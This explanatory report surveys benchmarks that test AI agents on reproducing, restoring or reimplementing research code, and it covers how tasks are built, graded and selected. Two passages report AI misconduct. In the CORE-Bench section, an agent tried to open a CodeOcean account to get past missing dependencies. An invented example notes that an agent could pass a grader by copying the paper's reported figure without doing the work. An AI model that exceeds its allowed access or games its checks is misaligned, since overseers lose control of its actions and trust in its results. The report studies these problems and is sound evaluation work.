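# Benchmarks that test AI agents on reproducing research code from public repositories: how tasks are chosen and judged

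## What is a research-code reproduction task, and why is it hard?

In a research-code reproduction task, an AI system receives a published paper, or a question about one of its results, along with the code that the paper's authors released, and must obtain the result again. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with one fixed way of grading them, which lets developers compare systems. CORE-Bench and SUPER, both from 2024, were among the first benchmarks of this kind. Some later benchmarks remove part of the code and require the system to restore it, while others withhold the code and require the system to rebuild the method from the paper.

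Reproduction tasks test computational reproducibility, which *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines as the ability to get a study's results again with the data and code that its authors provide. This takes no laboratory or new participants, so in principle anyone with the files should be able to do it. It is hard in practice because files are missing, the software they depend on has changed, and the instructions skip steps that the authors knew by heart.

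### Terms

The task is given to an agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop until it submits an answer. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory; Claude Code and Codex CLI are examples. Some scaffolds are general-purpose, while others are built for a single benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran CORE-Bench with both kinds, using its own generalist scaffold and CORE-Agent, which Siegel and colleagues had built for the benchmark. A score always depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a follow-up study of CORE-Bench, Codex CLI beat CORE-Agent by about 44 percentage points when both used GPT-5.4.

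A repository is a folder of files stored with their change history, usually on a public site such as GitHub. A commit is one saved state in that history, and a benchmark that specifies a commit gives every agent the same files even if the authors edit their code later. In the README file, the authors explain what the code does and how to run it. A dependency is a piece of outside software that the code requires, often in a particular version. A container packages a program with its dependencies and settings so that it runs the same way on different machines, and a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building one. Trained weights are the numbers that training a machine learning model produces, and anyone who has them can measure the model's accuracy without training it again. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and changing it can shift the result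 slightly.

### Reproduction, reimplementation and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's result again using whatever code and data its authors released. Reimplementation means coding the method from the paper's description, without the authors' code. Replication means testing the paper's claim again with new data or an independent study. For a psychology experiment, a reproducer runs the authors' analysis script, a reimplementer writes a new script from the methods section, and a replicator recruits new participants.

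Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. If the original script has a bug, a faithful reproduction will have it too, and the numbers will match. A result can also follow correctly from its data but not appear in new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replications gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims (55.1%).

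Researchers use these terms differently. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), an essay for a general audience in The Gradient, the machine learning researcher Edward Raff uses "independent reproducibility" for what this report calls successful reimplementation. He also cites Chris Drummond, who used "replicability" for running an author's own code. A benchmark with "replication" in its title may therefore test any of the three activities.

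### The five parts of a task

Every task has inputs for the agent, a machine it works on, a target, a budget and a grader. CORE-Bench, whose tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, includes a real example of each part.

At the hardest of CORE-Bench's three levels, the agent receives the paper's code and data with a README, but no Dockerfile. It has to install the dependencies itself and work out which command to run. Siegel and colleagues run each task on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer, which gives every agent the same hardware and keeps the grading code out of the agents' reach. Benchmark designers also decide whether the machine has internet access. During the original tests, one agent tried to open an account on CodeOcean, the source of the benchmark's papers, to look up missing dependencies. Siegel and colleagues then blocked that site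 in the released version.

The target is the single result the agent must obtain, with its configuration and metric. In a CORE-Bench question, the agent might have to report a neural network's test accuracy after the tenth pass through its training data, or a correlation that appears only in a plot. Many tasks include several such questions.

A budget caps the time, computing power or money an agent can use. Siegel and colleagues allowed two hours and $4 in model fees per task. To test whether a tight budget was causing failures, they also raised the fee limit to $10 on the hardest level of their training tasks. Their agent's success rate rose only from 26% to 31% with GPT-4o and did not change with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Most of the agents that failed had become stuck, often trying to install the same library repeatedly.

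The last part is the grader, which in CORE-Bench is a program that compares the agent's answers with the results of the researchers' own runs. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a paper presents a text classifier that sorts customer reviews by topic and reports 84.2% accuracy on a test set. The paper's repository contains the reviews, a short README, a dependency list and two training scripts, `train.py` and `train_v2.py`, but no trained weights. The dependency list omits the library that splits sentences into words and gives no version numbers for the others. The README does not specify which script produced the reported accuracy.

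| Part of the task | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The paper and the repository at one fixed commit |
| Machine | A container with Python, one graphics processor and access to a server for installing libraries |
| Target | Test-set accuracy of the classifier; the paper's figure is 84.2% |
| Budget | Eight hours |
| Grader | A script that accepts any accuracy within one percentage point of 84.2% |

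The agent installs the listed libraries and runs `train.py`, which crashes because the word-splitting library is missing. The agent installs the newest version, which treats punctuation differently from the version used for the paper but raises no error. Training finishes at 81.5%. The agent cannot tell from this result whether the paper is wrong, the library version is wrong, or `train.py` is an early draft. It then tries `train_v2.py`, which trains for longer, and gets 84.0% with one random seed and 84.6% with another.

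The crash was easy to diagnose because the error message named the missing library. The wrong version and the wrong script were harder to notice because each produced a believable number. An agent can also satisfy this grader without training anything by copying the 84.2% figure from the paper into its answer.

### How often people succeed

Skilled people regularly fail at this work, with or without the original code. In the largest record of reimplementation in machine learning, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. A paper passed if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He accepted a speed claim if his result was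 within the same order of magnitude, such as a 300-fold gain where the paper reported 700-fold. For comparisons between methods, he required at least 90% of the new method's rankings to hold up. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the paper's. By these fairly generous standards, he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%) and failed with 93.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest link. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a mostly complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training. He never succeeded with a paper that required a computing cluster. His success rate without using the authors'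 code did not differ significantly between papers that had released code and papers that had not. Raff emailed authors about 50 of the papers, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. A reply may have supplied the missing detail, though Raff allows that it may also have renewed his motivation. His longest effort took four and a half years, on and off.

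He did not log the cause of each failure at the time, but looking back, he names ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and small unstated settings that turned out to matter a lot.

Raff made all 255 attempts himself, which limits how well his 63.5% success rate generalizes. He calls it a lower bound because specialists might succeed in fields where he could not; he failed with every Bayesian and every fairness paper he tried. But his sample also biases the rate upward, because he began with well-known algorithms that others had implemented many times and for which he could consult lecture notes. The rate is best taken as one capable programmer's record at reimplementation, and it doesn't measure how often released code runs.

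That matters because Raff's study also appears in a table in which Siegel and colleagues collect failure rates from many fields, under a caption that says data and code were available. For Raff the caption is wrong, since he avoided the code on purpose, and the table counts 82 failures where he reports 93. Other rows describe work with the authors' code, but they measure different things:

- In finance, the table has 484 failures in 1,008 attempts. This agrees with Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, who ran the code of 168 research teams on the same raw data and got exactly the same results 52% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict test, and the code answered six set research questions instead of coming from separate published papers.
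- For a collection of mostly social science code, the table has 1,480 failures in 2,000 studies. The original rate is per file. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, ran more than 9,000 files in the statistics language R from a public archive, with no human help, and 74% of those with a clear outcome stopped with an error. Common causes were missing libraries, broken file paths and references to variables that did not exist, often because a file was missing or the code was incomplete.
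- In machine learning, the table has 10 failures among 28 papers from a 2022 challenge that invited volunteers to reproduce conference papers. Participants could reuse the authors' code, as Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023), in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, confirm, but their editorial contains no success rate. The count is Siegel and colleagues' own. In six of the 28 cases participants fell short even after they had talked to the authors.

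Studies from 2026 show more directly how much success depends on the material that the reproducer starts with. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), sampled 600 papers from 62 journals and found that data were available for only 24%. According to WesternU's summary of the study, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, analysts who had both data and code matched the reported numbers exactly for 77% of papers. The rate was about 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original source and write the code. With the original data but no code, it was 43% in the accepted manuscript. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) found a similar drop within a single set of 64 recent articles from one psychology journal. Of these, 58.2% were fully reproducible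 from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because the steps that turn raw data into final data were often missing.

Reproduction rates also depend on whether faults are repaired before failures are counted. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams reran 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and they reproduced the results in about 85% of cases. They corrected broken paths and added missing packages, and did not count these faults as failures. Trisovic and colleagues did count them on the first run, when 25% of R files ran. After a simple program automatically corrected paths, text encodings and missing libraries, 40% ran. The journals also differ, so repairs cannot explain the whole gap between 25% and 85%, but much of what stops research code is mundane and can be fixed by working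 through the error messages.

### Why test agents on this

Few people are willing to do this work. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) describes checking shared code as tedious, with repeated exchanges between checker and authors about missing files or paths that exist only on one computer. The post introduces Metacheck, a tool that looks for such mistakes using ordinary code and no AI. An agent can also try to fix them and rerun the script. In AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, their plain-language introduction to CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues argue that if agents did this reliably, authors could test their repositories before publication, and journals and reviewers could check far more papers than they do now.

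The other reason concerns how much AI research an agent can do without people. A new machine-learning method normally has to beat older ones, so the researcher must first get the older ones running. Siegel and colleagues therefore treat reproduction as a necessary step toward agents that conduct new research. It is far from sufficient, since an agent could rerun anyone's code and never have an idea worth testing. However, reproduction is much easier to grade than new research because the agent's output can be compared with a result that already exists.

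## What is the agent asked to do with the repository?

The same paper and repository can yield very different tasks, depending on how much of the original code the agent receives. The table shows this for the invented review classifier. In this example, the paper's new idea is a rule that gives rare topics more weight during training, and one function in the repository contains this rule.

| Task format | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
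|---|---|---|
| Run the released code | The full repository | Obtain the 84.2% accuracy |
| Run it under changed conditions | The full repository and a set of hotel reviews | Train the classifier on the hotel reviews and report its accuracy |
| Restore removed code | The paper and the repository without the weighting function | Write the function so that the classifier performs as before |
| Beat removed code | The repository without the weighting function | Write something that works better than the authors' rule |
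| Rebuild the method | The paper, but none of the authors' code | Write the whole classifier and rerun the experiments |
| Use what the authors released | The paper, the code and the reviews, but no trained weights | Work out how to train the classifier and obtain 84.2% |

### Running the released code

CORE-Bench turns each paper into three tasks with the same questions. At the Easy level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it receives a Dockerfile and written instructions, so a single Docker command installs the software and runs the code. At the Hard level, it receives neither the Dockerfile nor the file that starts the run, but a sentence in the task prompt indicates what to run.

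Because the questions are the same at every level, comparing results across levels helps show why an agent failed. An agent that fails at Easy has misread a log or a plot, while one that fails only at Hard could not install the software or find the right command. In 2024 the best agent solved 60% of Easy tasks, where the code had already been run, and 21% of Hard ones. Agents have improved so much since then that *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as effectively saturated.

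The agent does not write any part of the method at any level, and it can answer every question without understanding what the code computes. The gold answers come from the code's output, so a correct answer is not evidence that the numbers printed in the paper are right. The Medium level removes most of the difficulty of the invented example, because its Dockerfile would install the correct version of the word-splitting library. The agent would never learn that another version gives 81.5%.

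### Running it under changed conditions

Researchers who download a repository often want to use it on their own data. *SUPER* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, tests whether agents can do this with obscure repositories for language-processing research. The median repository in its main set has 14 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). Popular repositories are easier to run because they usually have better documentation and more people reporting faults.

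The team wrote the main set's 45 tasks by hand and hired experts to solve them. Some tasks repeat an experiment from the README, but wherever possible, the team chose a dataset or model that the documentation does not cover. Switching to it may require changing one line in a settings file or writing new code to load the data.

Each expert worked in a notebook, a document that divides a program into cells and keeps each cell's output. When an expert had to decide something the task left open, such as the value of a hyperparameter with no default, the team added that decision to the task's instructions. Two agents that do the work correctly should therefore get the same number. This makes grading fair, but it also spares the agent the guesswork that an incomplete README normally causes.

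The team also kept every task small enough to run in under ten minutes without a graphics processor, often by telling the agent to load only the first ten examples or to train for a single pass through the data. The 45 tasks measure whether an agent can configure unfamiliar code exactly as instructed and get it to run. They don't test a paper's claims, since accuracy on ten examples is too little evidence for that.

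The team made 152 smaller problems by removing cells from the experts' notebooks. The remaining cells run first, and the agent then has to fill one gap, such as resolving a conflict between two libraries or fixing an error that stops training. For the invented classifier, the agent might start just after `train.py` has crashed, with instructions to get training to finish. The strongest agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 46.1% of these problems but only 16.3% of the full tasks. Agents were better at fixing a specific error than at exploring a repository to learn how it was organized. The smaller problems favor that strength because someone has already identified and described what is wrong.

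SUPER's last set contains 604 automatically generated tasks, each from a different repository. They have no expert solutions, so a task counts as solved if its main script, for example the one that trains the model, runs without an error. By that standard, the invented run that ended at 81.5% with the wrong library version would succeed. The team offers this set for developing and training agents, not as a benchmark, but models ranked in mostly the same order on it as on the expert tasks.

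### Restoring removed code

Because an agent can run a repository without reading the paper, some benchmarks delete, or mask, part of the code to test whether the agent can write it from the paper's description. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 28 such tasks, drawn from 23 papers on language models. The agent receives the paper, the rest of the repository and a description of the missing function, which lists its purpose, inputs, outputs and the other files it depends on. The new function then has to pass about three tests in a container that the annotators prepared.

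This task tests only whether the agent can translate an equation or a procedure into code that fits a larger program. The agent does not have to install anything, run a full experiment, or decide how to divide the method into functions. Where the original code had no neat function for an algorithm, Yan and colleagues' annotators rearranged the code to create one. Their description of the function also gives the agent some of the information it would otherwise have to extract from the paper.

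In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) vary the amount of missing code. They use "replication" to mean reimplementation. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, draws on 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the repositories of four papers. They mask one to five functions at a time and give the agent a working installation, the command for the experiment and the paper with its numerical results removed. The agent writes the missing code, runs the experiment and reports the results, which must all be within 5% of those from the original code.

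With one function missing, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five most models passed almost none. Most of the drop is what multiplying the chances of restoring each function would predict, although Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that the work becomes much harder as it approaches a full reimplementation. An agent with a 36.5% chance of restoring any one function, independently of the others, would restore two in about 13% of cases and five in less than 1%. The observed 9.6% is only slightly lower than that 13%. The gap was wider for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which passed 2.1% against an expected 7%, so it may have had more difficulty when the missing functions depended on each other.

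The number of missing functions also changes which skill the task tests. Kim and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4o could still do fairly well without the paper when one function was missing. The surrounding code shows the function's name, where it is called and what form its result must take, which is often enough to write it. Having the paper made more difference as more functions were removed. A benchmark that masks single functions may therefore measure how well an agent infers code from its surroundings more than how well it reads research.

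With the 5% margin, any result from about 80.0% to 88.4% would pass for the invented classifier. If training without the weighting rule gives 81.5%, an agent could pass with a function that gives every topic the same weight.

In EXP-Bench, as Salunkhe and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a research question, a general description of the method and some starter code, but not the paper. It has to design the experiment as well as run it.

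### Beating the authors' code

In the formats above, the agent can at best match what the original authors did. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removes the original authors' method and lets the agent invent another. It uses the repositories of five papers that won distinctions at conferences in 2025, and keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods the original authors set out to improve on. The agent receives the research goal and the baselines' scores, but not the paper, and tries to beat the best baseline. The original authors' score is a second, higher target.

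Garikaparthi and colleagues cleaned the repositories by hand because a leftover setting or comment could reveal the deleted method. People then checked that the remaining code ran and contained no hint of the solution. The team also put the method back and obtained scores close to the published ones, which showed that the deletion had not damaged anything else. Agents could search the web, but the team blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

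An agent with GPT-5 beat the best baseline in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the authors' score. A low score could mean that the agent had no good idea or that it could not make a good idea work. To find out which, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran the agent again with a short description of the authors' idea. Its average score rose from 39% of the authors' score to 53%. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, it rose from 17% to 83%. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan restated the idea correctly, but its program never generated the artificial training data the method needs. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is the greater obstacle. The materials-science result suggests that the agent also lacked good ideas, as does the fact that it used the same basic recipe under different names in more than 20 runs on one task.

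*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, uses the original researchers' code as the standard for agents to meet. It has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. For 47 of them, the team deleted the code that implements a paper's main contribution and left everything that code depends on unchanged. The other task is an original code-breaking challenge. The tasks draw on 45 papers, some of which supplied more than one task.

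One task uses SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates the parts of a video to one another. SVG-EAR does some of this calculation exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that chooses what to calculate exactly and makes the estimates, but left the code that calls it. The agent has to write the missing functions and may edit only the files that held them. On every test clip, its version must take no more than 96% of the time the original takes, and three measures of image quality must stay close to the original's values. An agent can therefore "beat" SVG-EAR's authors with slightly worse results on some metrics, as long as it meets the threshold for every metric.

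The agent has five hours to change the code. It can submit versions at any time, up to a limit that ranges from 3 to 100 depending on the task, and a separate program scores each one on a development set. The agent then picks a final version, which the program runs on a hidden set that adds new cases, such as different database queries or random seeds. The agent cannot download the deleted code because its machine has no internet access. A model might have memorized that code in training, but an exact copy would not pass on tasks where the threshold requires an improvement.

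Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 28 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. The leaderboard has since grown to 20 models, according to a December 3 news report, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Opus 5.5 still leads, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with 26 passes each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 24 and GPT-6 Astra with 22. No other model has more than 11. Argon passed fewer than half of the tasks in the October paper, and Faisal does not explain the rise. A run with one of the top models costs roughly $17 to $40.

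A pass rate treats a near miss like a total failure, and one run per task leaves a lot to chance. Mang and colleagues therefore also fit a statistical model that gives each agent a strength and each metric a difficulty. The probability that a run meets the threshold on a metric is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ + u − β)),

where θ is the agent's strength, β is the metric's difficulty and u is how far that run fell above or below the agent's usual level. The team converts strengths into points, and ten extra points multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. By their estimate, u has a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than seven. Small differences between agents on this benchmark therefore mean little. On the same scale, the strongest agent has about an even chance of passing the median task.

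The team also read the agents' code, and found that passing and doing good work could come apart:

- In SVG-EAR, no agent passed. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation, but it missed the image-quality threshold on two clips.
- In a task about looking up a database entry without revealing which one, an agent with Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums. Faisal puts the saving at 27% of the data per lookup. No other passing agent came near that, yet GPT-6.1 Sol received a slightly higher score with a much smaller saving.
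- In a task about a circuit that decides which network packet to send next, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the three agents that passed. Its circuit was the fastest, but it was also the largest of the three and could not handle queues as large as those the original was designed for. The score ignores size.

Faisal writes that the agents rebuild known contributions rather than invent new ones. The checksums are a counterexample, since the authors' code had nothing like them. An agent can pass without reproducing the paper's method, because the judge accepts any code that meets the thresholds. FrontierCS 2 tests whether an agent can improve one part of a working system when somebody else has chosen the part, prepared the machine and defined what counts as better.

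### Rebuilding the method without the code

PaperBench, from 2025, gives the agent one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and none of the authors' code. The agent has to write the whole project and run its experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues explain that the benchmark's makers developed the scoring rubric with the papers' authors. The task is reimplementation, which Raff did by hand for 255 papers, although PaperBench's makers call it replication.

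The agent may not consult the papers' official repositories, but it may use other code. *ReproAgent* (2026) describes a system built for such tasks that searches for related repositories and models its own files on them. The difficulty of a task therefore varies with how much similar code other people have published. For the invented classifier, an agent could find plenty of text classifiers to adapt and would only have to write the weighting rule from the paper's description.

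This format covers the widest range of work on a known method of any discussed here. The agent plans the program, fills in settings that the paper omits and decides which experiments to run first. This breadth makes failures hard to interpret, because the agent may have misread an equation or the paper may have left out a step that nobody could guess. An agent restoring a single function can use the surrounding code to rule out many wrong readings, but here a mistake in loading the data can spoil every later result.

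Yan and colleagues objected in 2025 that agents could not yet rebuild an entire project, so the scores would give developers little guidance. They tested models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and their objection weakens as agents improve. Cost is a more lasting problem. In a comparison of benchmarks, Garikaparthi and colleagues list a budget of about $466 for PaperBench, more than 100 times that of CORE-Bench, and a 12-hour limit.

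### Using whatever the authors released

In all of these benchmarks, the designers decide what the agent receives. Salunkhe and colleagues leave that to the papers' authors. Their benchmark, RECLAIM, has 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, which they sort into three tiers by what the authors made public:

- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released code, data and trained weights, so the agent only has to run or evaluate the model.
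- **Retrain** (33 papers): the authors released code but no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): the authors released no code, so the agent writes the method from the paper. The data are still public.

The invented classifier belongs in Retrain. It would move to Run if its authors uploaded their trained weights, and to Reimplement if they deleted the repository but the reviews remained public elsewhere. Salunkhe and colleagues would exclude the paper if the reviews were private.

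In every tier, the agent starts with the paper's source text, any supplementary files and links to the released material. It also receives the target result, but not the configuration that produced it. For the classifier, it would know it has to reach 84.2% but would have to work out which script and settings to use. SUPER's instructions specify these choices. RECLAIM also provides no prepared installation, and the agent has to manage its allotted GPU time, which can be up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100.

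Salunkhe and colleagues argue that a benchmark made only of papers with working code cannot show how agents cope with other papers. Their benchmark includes both kinds, but this makes its tiers harder to compare. The best agent in each tier reproduced 41% of Run papers, 27% of Retrain papers and 15% of Reimplement papers. Missing code is the obvious explanation for the decline, but these results alone cannot prove it because each tier contains different papers, and authors who release nothing may also describe their methods less fully or work on other kinds of problem. CORE-Bench and AutoExperiment avoid this difficulty by varying how much help agents get with the same papers.

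### Finding new data

ReplicatorBench tests replication in the strict sense, so the agent has to find new data even if it has all the original files. For the invented classifier, it would need a new set of customer reviews with topic labels, and it would have to judge whether they resemble the originals closely enough for a fair comparison. The agent could do all of this correctly and still find that the weighting rule doesn't help.

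## How are papers and repositories selected?

Grading an agent fairly requires knowing that the paper's result can be reproduced. Checking this for an arbitrary paper can take an expert several hours, so benchmark designers look for papers that need less checking. Their selection rules also determine which kinds of research the benchmark leaves out.

### CORE-Bench: from 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

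Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their work in capsules. A capsule contains code, data, a Dockerfile and a script that runs everything, so most capsules run with little effort. They collected the details of all 5,090 capsules on the site. Of these, 1,657 were in Python or R and came from computer science (1,259), social science (270) or medicine (128). The remaining criteria reduced these to 90.

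| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The capsule belongs to a publicly accessible paper | The benchmark is about published research |
| The field is computer science, medicine or social science | Allows comparison between fields |
| The code is in Python or R | Allows comparison between languages |
| There is a README | Most papers' repositories have one |
| The code runs in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware | Limits time and cost |
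| The capsule is smaller than 10 GB | Limits storage and cost |
| One fairly simple command runs the code | The task prompt can describe it in a sentence |
| The output labels its figures, tables or files | A question can point to a specific result |
| Results vary little between runs | People can verify the answer |
| The code gives the same results on the team's own machines | Confirms that the task is possible |

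One capsule failed because its results varied too much between runs. It estimated a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second, so an agent could have run the code correctly and still been marked wrong against a single reference answer.

The final set has 37 papers from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Siegel and colleagues wanted similar numbers from each field, so they kept about 3% of the eligible computer science capsules but 20% of the medical ones. An average score on CORE-Bench therefore isn't representative of CodeOcean as a whole. Papers on CodeOcean are also unrepresentative of research in general, because authors who build a capsule have already done much of the work that makes code run elsewhere. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many real papers would fail their criteria, which they chose so that a high score on the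 benchmark would be possible.

### SUPER: repositories that few people use

*SUPER* draws its repositories from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code. Its team kept papers that work with text and have repositories from 2021 or later, then read a sample of these by hand. A repository was suitable if its README or one of its scripts described an experiment that could become a task. The main set has 45 repositories with one task each.

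These repositories have a median of 14 GitHub stars, far fewer than those in earlier benchmarks. The median is 12,557 in SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs in open-source software, and 9,632 in ML-Bench, which also asks agents to run machine-learning code. SUPER's 604 automatically generated tasks come from slightly better-known repositories, with a median of 23 stars.

The SUPER team hired its experts through the freelance website Upwork, after giving applicants a trial task that the team had already solved. It kept only the expert solutions that ran in its notebook environment and gave the same numbers, to within 0.01, when repeated. This excluded any solution that needed a different version of Python, which probably removed some of the hardest installations, because old code often depends on an old version of the language. Although SUPER's repositories are obscure, an expert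 managed to run code from each one in the main set.

### RECLAIM: from 3,414 papers to 100

Salunkhe and colleagues began with a conference instead of a collection of code, so they could include papers whose authors had released none.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 papers that are also on the preprint server arXiv | 3,414 |
| Random sample | 1,000 |
| Papers that an agent could fully verify | 687 |
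| Experimental papers with accessible data | 620 |
| Pool for checking by people | 200 |
| Final benchmark | 100 |

The agent in the third row used MiniMax-M2.7. It read each paper and its supplement, identified the central claim and looked for the code, data and trained weights. It counted an item as available only if it could reach it with its tools. Anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as missing.

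The agent could not fully verify 313 of the 1,000 papers. Papers with confusing or broken links may be harder to verify and to reproduce, so dropping them may leave the benchmark with easier papers than the conference as a whole. MiniMax-M2.7, which helped select the papers, was also one of the four models that Salunkhe and colleagues later tested. The selection might favor papers that this model handles well, but any such advantage was not enough to keep it from scoring lowest of the four.

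The team formed the pool of 200 by taking equal numbers of papers from the three tiers (Run, Retrain and Reimplement) and spreading them across several ranges of computing cost, starting with the cheapest in each range. People then opened the evidence for every decision about availability and replaced papers that had inaccessible files, required a paid model or exceeded the limit on computing time. For papers in the Reimplement tier, another model searched the web for code that the first agent might have missed.

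In RECLAIM, "verified" means that the files exist and can be downloaded. Nobody on its team reproduced the 100 results, whereas in CORE-Bench a person has run the code and obtained the answer.

### PaperBench: authors who agree to help

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) began with papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had chosen for special presentation. GPT-4o did the first round of filtering, which excluded purely theoretical papers, papers that mainly introduced software, and papers that needed several machines for training, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. A paper also had to describe its method in enough detail for someone to rebuild it.

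Starace and colleagues needed one author of each paper to help write its rubric, so they excluded papers when at least 75% of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, such as with certain commercial laboratories or countries. They read a random selection of the remaining papers and contacted authors until 20 of the 42 they contacted had agreed.

The authors' help makes the grading more reliable, and the agent also receives their clarifications in a document attached to the paper. But relying on this help makes the sample less typical. Raff succeeded far more often with papers whose authors answered his emails. A benchmark that uses only papers with helpful authors, and gives the agent their clarifications, probably overstates how well an agent would do with an ordinary paper and no one to ask.

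### SocSci-Repro-Bench: results that never change

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) introduce SocSci-Repro-Bench in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They searched the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for 13 topics, such as misinformation and inequality, and kept the top 25 results for each, for a maximum of 325 papers. They searched mainly in *Nature*, *Science*, their sister journals and *PNAS*, partly because such journals are more likely to require authors to share data and code. They used a GPT model to find papers that included the location of their data and code. People then removed papers without usable data or analysis code, and papers whose code wasn't in R, Python or Stata. They ran the code for the remaining papers and excluded any that produced fewer than two of the figures or tables in the main text, which left 54 papers.

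The last rule applies to individual results. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one question about a study of vaccine misinformation because the answer came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They dropped another because its F-statistic, a number used to compare groups, was 3.73 twice and 3.74 once. They wrote 221 tasks, including ten for which the data are missing and the right answer is "No Data".

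Alizadeh and colleagues' rule makes it easy to attribute a wrong answer to the agent. It also excludes results that depend on chance, such as those from simulations without a fixed random seed. CORE-Bench is more lenient, since its grader accepts a range of values for the 17 of its 181 questions whose answers vary slightly. If a hypothetical review classifier scored 84.0% with one seed and 84.6% with another, Alizadeh and colleagues' rule would exclude it, while a tolerance of one percentage point would accept both results.

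### What limits on cost and access exclude

Three of these benchmarks limit how much computing time a task may need. SUPER allows ten minutes without a graphics processor, CORE-Bench 45 minutes, and RECLAIM 96 hours on an Nvidia H100. Even RECLAIM's limit rules out training a large language model from scratch. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues choose the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports a paper's main claim, so a paper about a large model can stay in the benchmark if it also reports a small one. They estimate that 59 of their 100 tasks need eight hours or less. Starace and colleagues' selection rules set no maximum time, but they exclude the largest experiments by banning training across several machines.

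Excluding papers that need a lot of computing time probably raises scores. On the 12 papers in RECLAIM that need the most, between 32 and 96 hours each, four agents had one success in 48 attempts between them, compared with 73 in 400 across the whole benchmark. These papers differ in more than computing time, since eight of the 12 have no released code. The agents used only about 6% of the time available for these papers, so running out of time did not cause the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments needing more computing time are also more complicated, since they more often require full training.

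To keep costs predictable, Salunkhe and colleagues removed the 15 papers in their pool of 200 that needed a paid or closed model. Starace and colleagues exclude papers that depend on services that change often, unless the agent can replace or omit that part. These rules make sense for a benchmark that has to work next year, but they leave out many studies of the strongest commercial language models.

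Rules about data access mostly affect research on people. Researchers often have to apply to use medical records or confidential surveys, and RECLAIM treats data that require an application as unavailable. About 5% of its 687 verified papers were blocked because something essential was inaccessible. Starace and colleagues exclude any study that would need new participants or new human labels.

Software licenses can also exclude papers. CORE-Bench includes only Python and R code, which leaves out Stata, a commercial statistics program that many social scientists use. Alizadeh and colleagues include 36 tasks that use Stata. Copyright can also limit selection, because a benchmark needs permission to distribute copies of other people's work. RECLAIM's public dataset contains links and descriptions but not the text of the papers. This reduces the copyright problem, but the tasks depend on files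 that the original authors could delete.

### Equal or proportional sampling

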